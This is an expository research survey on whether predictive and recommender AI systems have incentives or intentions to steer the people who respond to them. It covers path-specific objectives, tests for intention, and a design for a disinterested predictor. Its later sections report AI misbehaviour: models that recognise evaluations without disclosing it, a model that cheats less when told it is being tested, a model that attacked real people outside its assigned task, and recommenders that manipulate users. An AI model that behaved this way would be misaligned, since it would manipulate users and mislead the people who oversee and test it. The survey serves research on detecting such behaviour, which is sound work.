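Carey and colleagues point out that this incentive depends on two links, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to the reward. Designers can do little about the first link, but they can remove the second because they choose the reward. In the redesigned system, they reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This replaces the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward with an arrow from the model of the original opinions.

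The system still uses a forecast of the user to choose posts, and it depends on the forecast more than before because the forecast now also determines the reward. The posts can still change the user's opinions, since the arrow between them remains. But such a change no longer affects the reward, so the system cannot gain by causing it.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which the redesign changes what the system shows. The system lines up five posts, and the user must click on each post to see the next. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a system rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas.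 The redesigned system uses the user's original opinions, which give every panda post a 40% chance of a click. It predicts 0.66 clicks for pandas and 0.97 for cats, so it shows cats.

The company gives up about half of its clicks in this example, so it might resist the redesign. The redesign also needs a model of what the user would have clicked on before the system influenced them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks on each post as if the system had offered only that post. The commenter replies that learning from one post per user would leave much less data, and that a model that pools clicks from many users could not easily separate their original opinions from their influenced ones.

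### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the redesign in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment delicate if designers would struggle to specify what they want there and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. An asset's price can be another, because the law may forbid a trader to move it on purpose.

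A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variables. The designers choose a default action, work out how the delicate variables would have developed under it, and score the system's real action as though those variables had developed that way. The score of action a is U(a, Z_ā), where Z stands for the delicate variables and ā for the default action.

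In a small test environment, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the path-specific objective, the program is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the program takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues saw this when they made the program act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. The program responded to where the person was but had no incentive to move them.

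The choice of default strongly affects what a forecaster predicts. Suppose the petrol website's designers treat drivers' behaviour as delicate and take a forecast of 0% as the default. They then score each forecast against what drivers would have done after reading 0%. In that case the pumps run dry 20% of the time, so the best forecast is 20%. But once the website publishes 20%, the pumps run dry 28% of the time, so the forecast would have been accurate only if the website had published 0% instead. If the designers use the previous forecast as the default and update it each round, the forecasts approach one third, as they do under repeated retraining.

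Designers can also remove paths according to when their effects occur. *MONA* (2025) studies a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The paper uses the graphical test to prove that a system choosing an action under this method has a control incentive on the next state and on these two rewards, but not on later states or rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive on all of them.

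Path-specific objectives depend on strong assumptions. The designers must know the causal graph and be able to observe the delicate variables at least in part, which is hard when those variables are beliefs. They also have to decide which variables count as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues treat this as an ethical choice.

Designers also need to know what would have happened under the default action, and when there is more than one step, no experiment can show this without further assumptions. Suppose a post makes someone stay longer on the site, and this affects both their later opinions and their later clicks. To isolate the permitted effect, an experimenter would need the person's clicks to respond to the longer stay while their opinions respond to the shorter one. Designers can calculate such a case in a simulation, where they control all the randomness. Elsewhere they have to approximate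 it, for example by assuming that the delicate variables stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues note that even inaccurate approximations remove the incentive to influence those variables, provided the assumed values don't depend on the system's action.

### Influence that remains without the incentive

A system can change people's opinions without an incentive to do so. If every available post is inflammatory, users will become angrier whichever ones the system chooses. Farquhar and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A system that tries to satisfy only the user's current interests will then radicalise them as reliably as one that aims to.

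Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive to influence delicate variables makes a system safe only if those variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove stability, though one counterexample can disprove it. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted more slowly without the incentive, but they drifted even when the recommendations were random.

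Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem can go beyond accidental side effects. In their example, a mobile game is designed to sell equipment to new players and chooses their opponents. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may conclude that the sword decided the match and buy one, although a plain longsword works equally well. To remove the incentive to choose such opponents, the designers score each match by what the player would buy if their ranking of the items had not changed. This works if the match teaches the player only that swords are useful, because the player would then buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent the game had chosen.

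But matches still affect what players know about the game, and the designers have left this knowledge on a path to the reward. If players' knowledge and their rankings tend to change together, the game may choose opponents for what they teach and thereby shift the rankings too. Armstrong and Gorman warn that the system can then learn to behave as if it were manipulating the rankings on purpose. Carey and colleagues had similarly cautioned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

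One of the framework's developers replied that a system can indeed still influence a variable that has no control incentive. By then the developers had added the word "instrumental" to the term, to distinguish control as a means to reward from control as a side effect. This answers the objection to the definition, because inducement also excludes side effects. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly describe their system as not intending to affect the delicate variables, following an existing formal definition of intention. The reply is less useful to the player who buys the expensive sword, or to an auditor who sees only which opponents the game chose.

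### Targets who know the policy

The diagrams so far treat the target agent as part of the environment, with a fixed way of reacting. A multi-agent influence diagram instead gives each agent its own decisions and rewards, and models every agent as strategic (*Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, 2025). In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add causal arrows to these diagrams and call the result causal games. They also draw a separate node for each agent's decision rule, so that one agent's rule can depend on another's.

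With a causal diagram, an analyst can distinguish a target that reacts to what a forecaster does from one that reacts to the forecaster's known policy. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker who may go to university before applying for a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The only information available to the firm's automated hiring system is whether the worker went to university. The system's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard worker.

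There is an equilibrium in which workers never go to university and the hiring system would reject anyone who did. Suppose someone secretly forces the worker to go. The hiring system applies its existing rule and rejects the worker, whose expected payoff is −1.5, the average cost of university. If the firm knows before it sets its rule that the worker will be forced to go, it will realise that a degree carries no information about effort. It does better on average by hiring than by rejecting, so the worker gets the job and an expected payoff of 3.5. The worker goes to university in both cases, but the hiring system responds differently because the firm knows the worker's policy in only one.

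Hammond and colleagues call the secret change a post-policy intervention and the announced one a pre-policy intervention. In the diagram, the first sets the worker's action and leaves every decision rule unchanged. The second sets the worker's decision rule, which affects the firm's decision rule through an arrow connecting them. A game can have several equilibria, so the same intervention can have several possible effects. For instance, if the hiring system was already accepting graduates, secretly forcing the worker to go to university gives an expected payoff of 3.5.

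The bank's depositors react to a forecaster's action, since they see the printed number, whereas the lender's applicants react to its policy. Applicants fill in their forms before the lender's model scores them, so in a diagram of a single loan the arrow runs from the form to the decision. The graphical test finds a response incentive on the form but no instrumental control incentive, even though the lender's choice of model can change what applicants write.

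To capture this, an analyst can treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision, which Everitt and colleagues' framework allows. The path is now

lender's policy → applicants' policy → form → score

and the test finds an instrumental control incentive on the form. Which diagram applies depends on how the lender trains its model. If engineers fit the model to old forms, they hold the applicants' behaviour fixed, and the diagram of a single loan describes what the training rewards. If they try several models in public and keep the one that scores best after applicants have adapted, they need the diagram with policies in it. An auditor who drew only the first would miss the incentive.

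### What the test leaves open

An instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies, so finding one shows that an incentive is present, but not that training has revealed it or that the system pursues it. Carey and colleagues say their analysis does not depend on how a system is built, but assumes the system is capable enough to do what earns it reward. If a system has learned a goal other than maximizing its score, a diagram of the score could miss an incentive that the system acts on.

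The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The path from forecast to withdrawals is the same whether the newspaper has ten readers or a million, although with ten readers the steering term may be too small to matter. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. The test is therefore more informative when it finds no path, because this rules out the incentive for every set of functions that fits the diagram.

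Even this result depends on the diagram's arrows being correct. Designers know some of them from having built the system, such as what it observes and what the reward formula contains. The arrows that run through people are much less certain, and correlations in past data may not be enough to establish them. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point to a result showing that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

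An analyst can also miss an incentive by drawing too few nodes. A single arrow from posts to clicks correctly summarizes the social media example, where posts affect clicks partly by changing opinions. But without a node for opinions, the diagram can't show whether the system has an incentive to change them.

Routine maintenance can make a correct diagram wrong. Suppose a company rewards its system for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, and the test finds no path from posts to reward through their influenced opinions. A year later the predictions are out of date, so an engineer retrains the click model on recent clicks, which come from users whose opinions the system has already influenced. If the company also trains the system to maximise reward across several such updates, there is a new path from posts to influenced opinions, to recent clicks, to the retrained model, and then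 to the reward. The system can again increase its reward by changing users' opinions, although the reward formula is the same.

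## Testing whether a system acts in order to cause a response

An instrumental control incentive is a property of the task, so two systems with the same task have the same incentive, whatever their reasons for acting. Testing whether a system acts on that incentive requires a definition of acting for a reason that applies to machines. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow without watering, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

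This definition excludes side effects, even ones the agent foresees. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the loss of the car. Similarly, an honest forecaster who foresees that a gloomy number will frighten depositors does not intend to frighten them.

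Means count as intended along with ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends each of these steps, because it would be able to skip any step that was certain to happen without its help. Likewise, a system that frightens depositors in order to be proved right intends the panic, even if it gains only from the score.

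### Several reasons and particular circumstances

The definition needs refining because an agent can have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5, so giving is worth 7 overall. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If two were certain, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would not give. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were guaranteed anyway. Each of Alice's three benefits is intended because it belongs to such a pair. She also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but this is not intended because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

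A further refinement deals with chance. A spy in an enemy navy signals to submarines, hoping to send them into a minefield that may lie to the east or west. The spy intentionally sends them east when the mines are to the east, and west when the mines are to the west. But sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The final definition therefore specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended an outcome, and again includes only as many circumstances as it takes to remove the reason for acting.

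To state this formally, Ward and colleagues compare the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ from a reference set of policies it could have followed. They choose a set of variables Y and a set of circumstances W, and require that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π whenever W holds]

The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in W if this inequality holds and no smaller choice of variables or circumstances would satisfy it. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Louis is driving to murder his uncle when he grows so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he did not intend the death he caused.

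### A recommender with two equally good policies

The main example is a system that recommends videos. Its user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system is given this preference as input. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste, and the system gets a reward of 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. It can therefore get the maximum reward either by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive content.

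Ward and colleagues conclude that a system with the addictive policy intends the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would do just as well. Their definition gives the same result for a system with the matching policy, although only the addictive policy exploits a weakness. It also can't explain why a system chose addictive content over matching content, because the two do equally well even when the user isn't guaranteed to watch.

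An examiner can tell the two policies apart by changing how the user responds. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who isn't tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their taste. The addictive policy earns nothing with this user, so a capable system that had relied on temptation would have to change what it shows, while one that had been matching tastes could keep showing the same content.

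### Earlier and rival criteria

The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also ask what an agent would do if its action made no difference to an outcome. They distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending to bring about one of its values. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because in their account an agent intends only the best of the outcomes it considers possible.

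This last condition is a problem when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system more than anything it could do itself. Ward and colleagues point out that, under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under their own definition, it never intends this. They prove that, under that definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

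Both accounts depend on which alternatives the examiner considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but only the second if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. To learn why a newspaper printed a 100% chance of a bank run, an examiner should compare this with printing 90%, because a comparison with printing nothing may show only that the newspaper wanted a story.

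The result also depends on how the model divides events into variables. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley counts as intending the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, they count as intending the death too. An auditor could similarly reach opposite conclusions about whether a newspaper intended its readers' losses, depending on whether the diagram separated those losses from the bank's failure.

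In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask more broadly whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse between two squares. Cheese lies on the right 90% of the time, but the floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the water, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

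By this criterion, many trained systems are not agents by themselves. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training adapts to consequences but the finished policy does not. If a newspaper's system no longer adapts, an examiner may have to retrain it under new conditions to learn why it prints what it does, and that would test the training as much as the system.

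*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats the question as one of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some allowance for error, than by guessing at random. Any behaviour looks purposeful if the observer can invent a goal to fit it, so the measure allows only goals about the state of the world, not about the system's own actions. A mouse that goes right from habit will still score as high as one that wants cheese if the cheese is mostly on the right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The 2024 measure's dependence on the chosen variables and alternatives supports this view, but comparing one system's outputs under two conditions requires less interpretation than only watching it work.

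### Inferring reasons from behaviour

Researchers can seldom read a system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. The examiner fixes an outcome at the value the system's policy would have produced, then lets the system respond to the change. If the system adopts a different policy, it intended the outcome. As before, the examiner may have to fix other outcomes at the same time. The examiner does not need to know what the system values.

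The behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it responds to every intervention with a policy that maximises its expected utility. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when doing so strictly increases that utility. Without the second condition, a system that already had the outcome it sought might keep producing its original output because stopping brought no benefit. An examiner can reduce this problem by adding a small penalty for that output.

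Ward and colleagues also prove that the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive applies to their definition of intention. If a causal diagram has no path from the decision through an outcome to the utility, the system has neither an incentive to control that outcome nor an intention to cause it. If there is a path, the incentive depends on what the best policies would gain or lose from controlling the outcome, while the intention depends on why this system chose its policy.

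Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end, and agents trained on such levels reliably reach it. When researchers guaranteed one of these agents the coin by putting it directly in front of the agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course. On ordinary levels, both kinds of agent would have collected the coin equally well.

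Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote a prompt, added a sentence that fixed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of the model's answer changed. In one case they told the model to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It still hinted when the user's question mentioned an apple, but not when the question already mentioned a banana. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues knew the correct answer because they had given the model these goals, and the test results matched it.

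The other cases are harder to interpret. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. But the ambulance changes what counts as good advice, and a printed leaflet with a line for each situation could contain the same two answers.

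In the last case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. The user then repeated the request, adding that they already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4.

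### Holding the response fixed

When the system is a forecaster, the examiner can easily guarantee the target's response by continuing to publish the original forecast and showing the system's new forecasts only to the scorer. Readers then go on behaving as they did, whatever the system now forecasts. The examiner tells the system about this arrangement, or retrains it under those conditions, and compares its new forecast with the old one.

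Cutting the channel means that readers see no forecast at all. This may sound like the same test, but the petrol website shows the difference. Its accurate forecast is one third, but the forecast with the lowest loss is 0%, which keeps drivers calm. Suppose that drivers who see no forecast fill up as usual, so the pumps run dry 20% of the time. Two capable forecasters, one aiming at accuracy and the other at the lowest loss, would then print these numbers:

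| Forecaster | Normal conditions | Response held fixed | Channel cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at accuracy | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Aims at the lowest loss | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Cutting the channel changes both forecasts, but for different reasons. The accurate forecast falls from 33% to 20% because the true chance of a shortage does. The forecaster that aims at the lowest loss moves from 0% to 20%. Its true chance is 20% with or without the channel, but once nobody reads its forecast, it no longer has to print 0% to keep drivers calm. Holding the drivers' response fixed also moves this forecaster from 0% to 20%, because its forecast can no longer affect them and printing 20% lowers its loss from 0.20 to 0.16. The accurate forecast stays at 33%, since drivers who have read "33%" empty the pumps 33% of the time. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the forecaster that moved from 0% to 20% when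 the response was held fixed had intended to keep drivers calm.

A forecast can change even if the website never aimed to influence anyone. A website that retrains on each week's outcomes may have reached 52% on its way down to one third. When drivers respond to a forecast of 52%, the pumps run dry 41% of the time, so the next forecast will be 41%. To distinguish this from steering, the examiner can reopen the channel and continue the original training. A website that was still adjusting to outcomes will settle at one third, while one that was acting to influence drivers will return to 0%.

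Holding the response fixed can also miss inducement by a truthful forecaster. Suppose the newspaper's owner has bet on the bank's failure and the system prints only accurate forecasts. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would each be accurate if printed, and the system prefers 90%. If the examiner holds depositors to what they do after reading "90%", the system will still print 90%, because any other number would now be wrong. The refinement for systems with several reasons covers this case. The bank's failure and a good accuracy grade together form a smallest set of outcomes that would remove the system's reason for printing 90%, so it intends both. In practice, the examiner could reverse the owner's bet and see whether the forecast moves to 10%. This is closer to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, since it changes what the system's actions achieve for it.

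Cutting the channel, so that the target never sees the output, is a more useful test when the output would not otherwise depend on the target's behaviour. If a language model flatters a user to win approval, it should flatter less in an assessment that the user will never see. If it flatters just as much, that is some evidence that the flattery is a habit.

### Habit, weak ability and stray information

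When a system acts from habit, testing it can fail to reveal that training selected its policy for the policy's effects. Suppose training led the petrol website's system to print 0% a year ago because this kept drivers calm, and the engineers then froze it. It will print 0% even if nobody can read it, so a test of the frozen system will find no intention. If the engineers repeat the training with the drivers' response held fixed and get 20%, they will know that training led to 0% because of its effect on drivers. Researchers use small test environments to make a similar comparison for learning algorithms.

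A system may also fail to adapt because it can't work out what the change means. It may have learned that alarming headlines bring readers but be unable to reason about a newspaper that nobody reads. Such a system violates the assumption of robust optimality, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models satisfy that assumption. An examiner can separately ask the system to predict what readers will do after the change. If its predictions are wrong, an unchanged output is only weak evidence that it did not intend to influence readers.

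False positives are likely when the examiner makes the change in words, as the C-4 case shows. Language models' answers vary with small details of a prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The examiner therefore needs many runs and control sentences that resemble the guarantee but don't guarantee the response. The apple served this purpose in the banana test. Ward and colleagues' demonstrations used only one conversation for each condition, so they don't show how often the test would be wrong.

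### Systems that recognise the test

Telling a model that readers will behave the same whatever it prints is unusual in ordinary work, so a capable model may infer that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognize tests, notes that this recognition can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test for inducement, a model could deliberately keep its output the same across conditions to appear innocent.

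The problem is growing with newer models. Anthropic, an AI company, found in internal investigations that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were the most situationally aware of its recent models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs on models before release. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

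Examiners can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier tests by the Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour.

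That may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour on obvious traps did not extend to all tasks. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

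The experiment suggests a control for tests of inducement. An examiner could add the same line about testing to both the open-response and fixed-response conditions. If the line alone changes the output as much as the guarantee does, the guarantee may affect the system only by signaling that it is being tested. The examiner could instead fix the response over many rounds without announcing it, so that the system learns from outcomes that the response is fixed, as the mouse learns about the cheese. This takes longer and works only for systems that are still learning or can learn within a long conversation.

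### What a model's internals could add

If an examiner instead asks a model for its reasons, the answers may not match what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned cybersecurity task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If a model's stated beliefs conflict like this, an examiner can't take them as the beliefs that the subjective definition requires.

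Testers who measure a network's internal activity may be harder to mislead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the activity of six models. For each model, the best probe scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from deployment prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the networks contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it.

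A test for inducement has to establish whether a system prefers one number to another because of the panic each would cause among depositors. A probe that finds a representation of that panic can't establish this, because an honest forecaster also has to predict how depositors will react if its published number is to be right. The probe will therefore find the representation in both honest and steering systems.

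Anthropic has tried to connect a model's awareness of being tested to its choices. As cheema describes, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it. The judge found that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much. The same objection would apply to a similar score for whether a model expects its answer to make the user agree.

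Changing a system's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An examiner who can adjust activations in this way could suppress the model's recognition of the test and then hold the target's response fixed.

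The examiner could, in principle, also impose the guarantee inside the model. Researchers would have to find where the newspaper's system represents the withdrawals that each candidate number would cause. They could then hold that representation constant across the candidates and see whether the system still preferred the same number. This test would come closest to the subjective definition, which concerns the agent's own model of what its actions cause. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a related test for goals defined over a network's hidden states, but its experiments so far use small artificial decision problems.

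## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

A finished system's reasons are hard to establish, so some researchers want to train forecasters without ever rewarding them for the responses they cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict the team's results. The player could forecast a defeat and then throw the game. LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing a predictor that could forecast the effects of its own forecasts without gaining anything from those effects.

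Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the chance that y is true. Training pushes Q towards a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior, P_0, which gives a probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and updates it on a dataset D_n of n observations:

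P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The prior and the data fully determine this number, so nobody's wishes about how readers should react can affect it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if its training likewise gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

### What training may not use

A predictor trained on human text could learn to imitate people who write to persuade. Bengio and colleagues therefore want engineers to record most text as something that somebody wrote. If a depositor posts that a bank is finished, for instance, engineers would record that a depositor wrote this on a certain day. Whether the bank is finished is a separate unknown that the predictor has to estimate to explain the post. The predictor can then learn how frightened depositors write and act without learning to imitate them.

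Each training run uses only records that exist when it begins. If a newspaper later prints a forecast that a bank will fail and the bank then fails, engineers may add the failure to the dataset for a future run, but it must not affect the current one.

The predictor also has to treat its published answers as interventions. For example, it learns to estimate how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed a forecast of 90%, written Q(run | do(print = 90%)). Because the forecast is set from outside, it gives no evidence about the bank's finances and should change only what the predictor expects to happen after it is printed.

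During training, the predictor can reason from a printed forecast to withdrawals and then to failure. Errors about the later events can correct its beliefs about how depositors behave, but no training signal must flow back through the printed forecast to make that forecast more convenient. This resembles the stop-gradient training that leaves out the steering term. Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this with one loss for explaining past data, another for predicting future events, and a stop-gradient that keeps the second loss from altering beliefs about the past. They have not yet analysed whether this is enough to satisfy their formal requirement.

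The last restriction is that engineers must choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, using only the fixed dataset. If they kept whichever copy's published forecasts later came true most often, they would favour copies whose forecasts had influenced readers' behaviour.

On the petrol website, a predictor trained this way would learn the drivers' whole reaction function. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, would then look for a number q that the predictor still endorses once q is public:

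q = Q(pumps run dry | do(print = q))

The only solution is a forecast of one third. A calming forecast of 0% fails because the predictor would expect the pumps to run dry 20% of the time after it. In ordinary stop-gradient training, the network itself settles on a number to print, whereas here it only predicts what would happen after each possible number.

This approach depends on good answers to hypothetical questions, most of which nobody will ever test. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project, that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. A predictor could then learn something about published forecasts in general, though perhaps not how drivers in this town would react to one.

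### Who chooses the number

For the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, so the scaffold has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, and they allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention an alternative rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. On the most natural reading, that is 60%, the closest of the three to an even chance, and the bank would then probably fail.

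A scaffold that prints a forecast of 10% because that number keeps depositors calm is inducing their response. The design moves inducement out of the network's weights, where it is hard to detect, and into a written rule. This makes the inducement easier to audit, but whoever writes the rule decides which accurate forecast the depositors see.

If no accurate forecast exists, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. In the social distancing example, where a forecast above 50% prevents the infections it predicts, that forecast is 50%. Many infections are then certain, so even this forecast is off by 50 percentage points.

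A guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing the answer would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the chance of a run is 8% if the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing a forecast of 10% raises the log-odds by 0.2, 60% raises them by 2.8, and 90% by 4.6. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would release only the 10% forecast.

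Withholding an answer may not be the cautious option for a newspaper that prints a forecast every day, because depositors might find a suddenly missing forecast more alarming than a number. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option.

### Relabelling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when everything else about them is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a formal property, consequence-invariance, which a predictor has if its answers would stay the same when equally likely futures were swapped.

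A world, in their mathematics, is a complete assignment of values to everything that the system can describe, past and future. A relabelling σ sends each world to another, subject to three conditions. It must be reversible, it must leave the past of every world unchanged, and it must leave the prior probability of every event unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every relabelling of this kind,

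Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

whenever the predictor can answer both questions. Here σy is the statement that y turns into after the relabelling.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. Swapping heads and tails in every future leaves the past and the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give both the same probability. Now suppose the coin's bias is unknown and it has landed heads in 70 of its last 100 tosses. Futures with heads are more likely given that past, so the swap changes the prior. The definition then doesn't constrain this prediction, and the predictor can favour heads.

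The Bayesian posterior has the property, and the proof takes a few steps. By definition,

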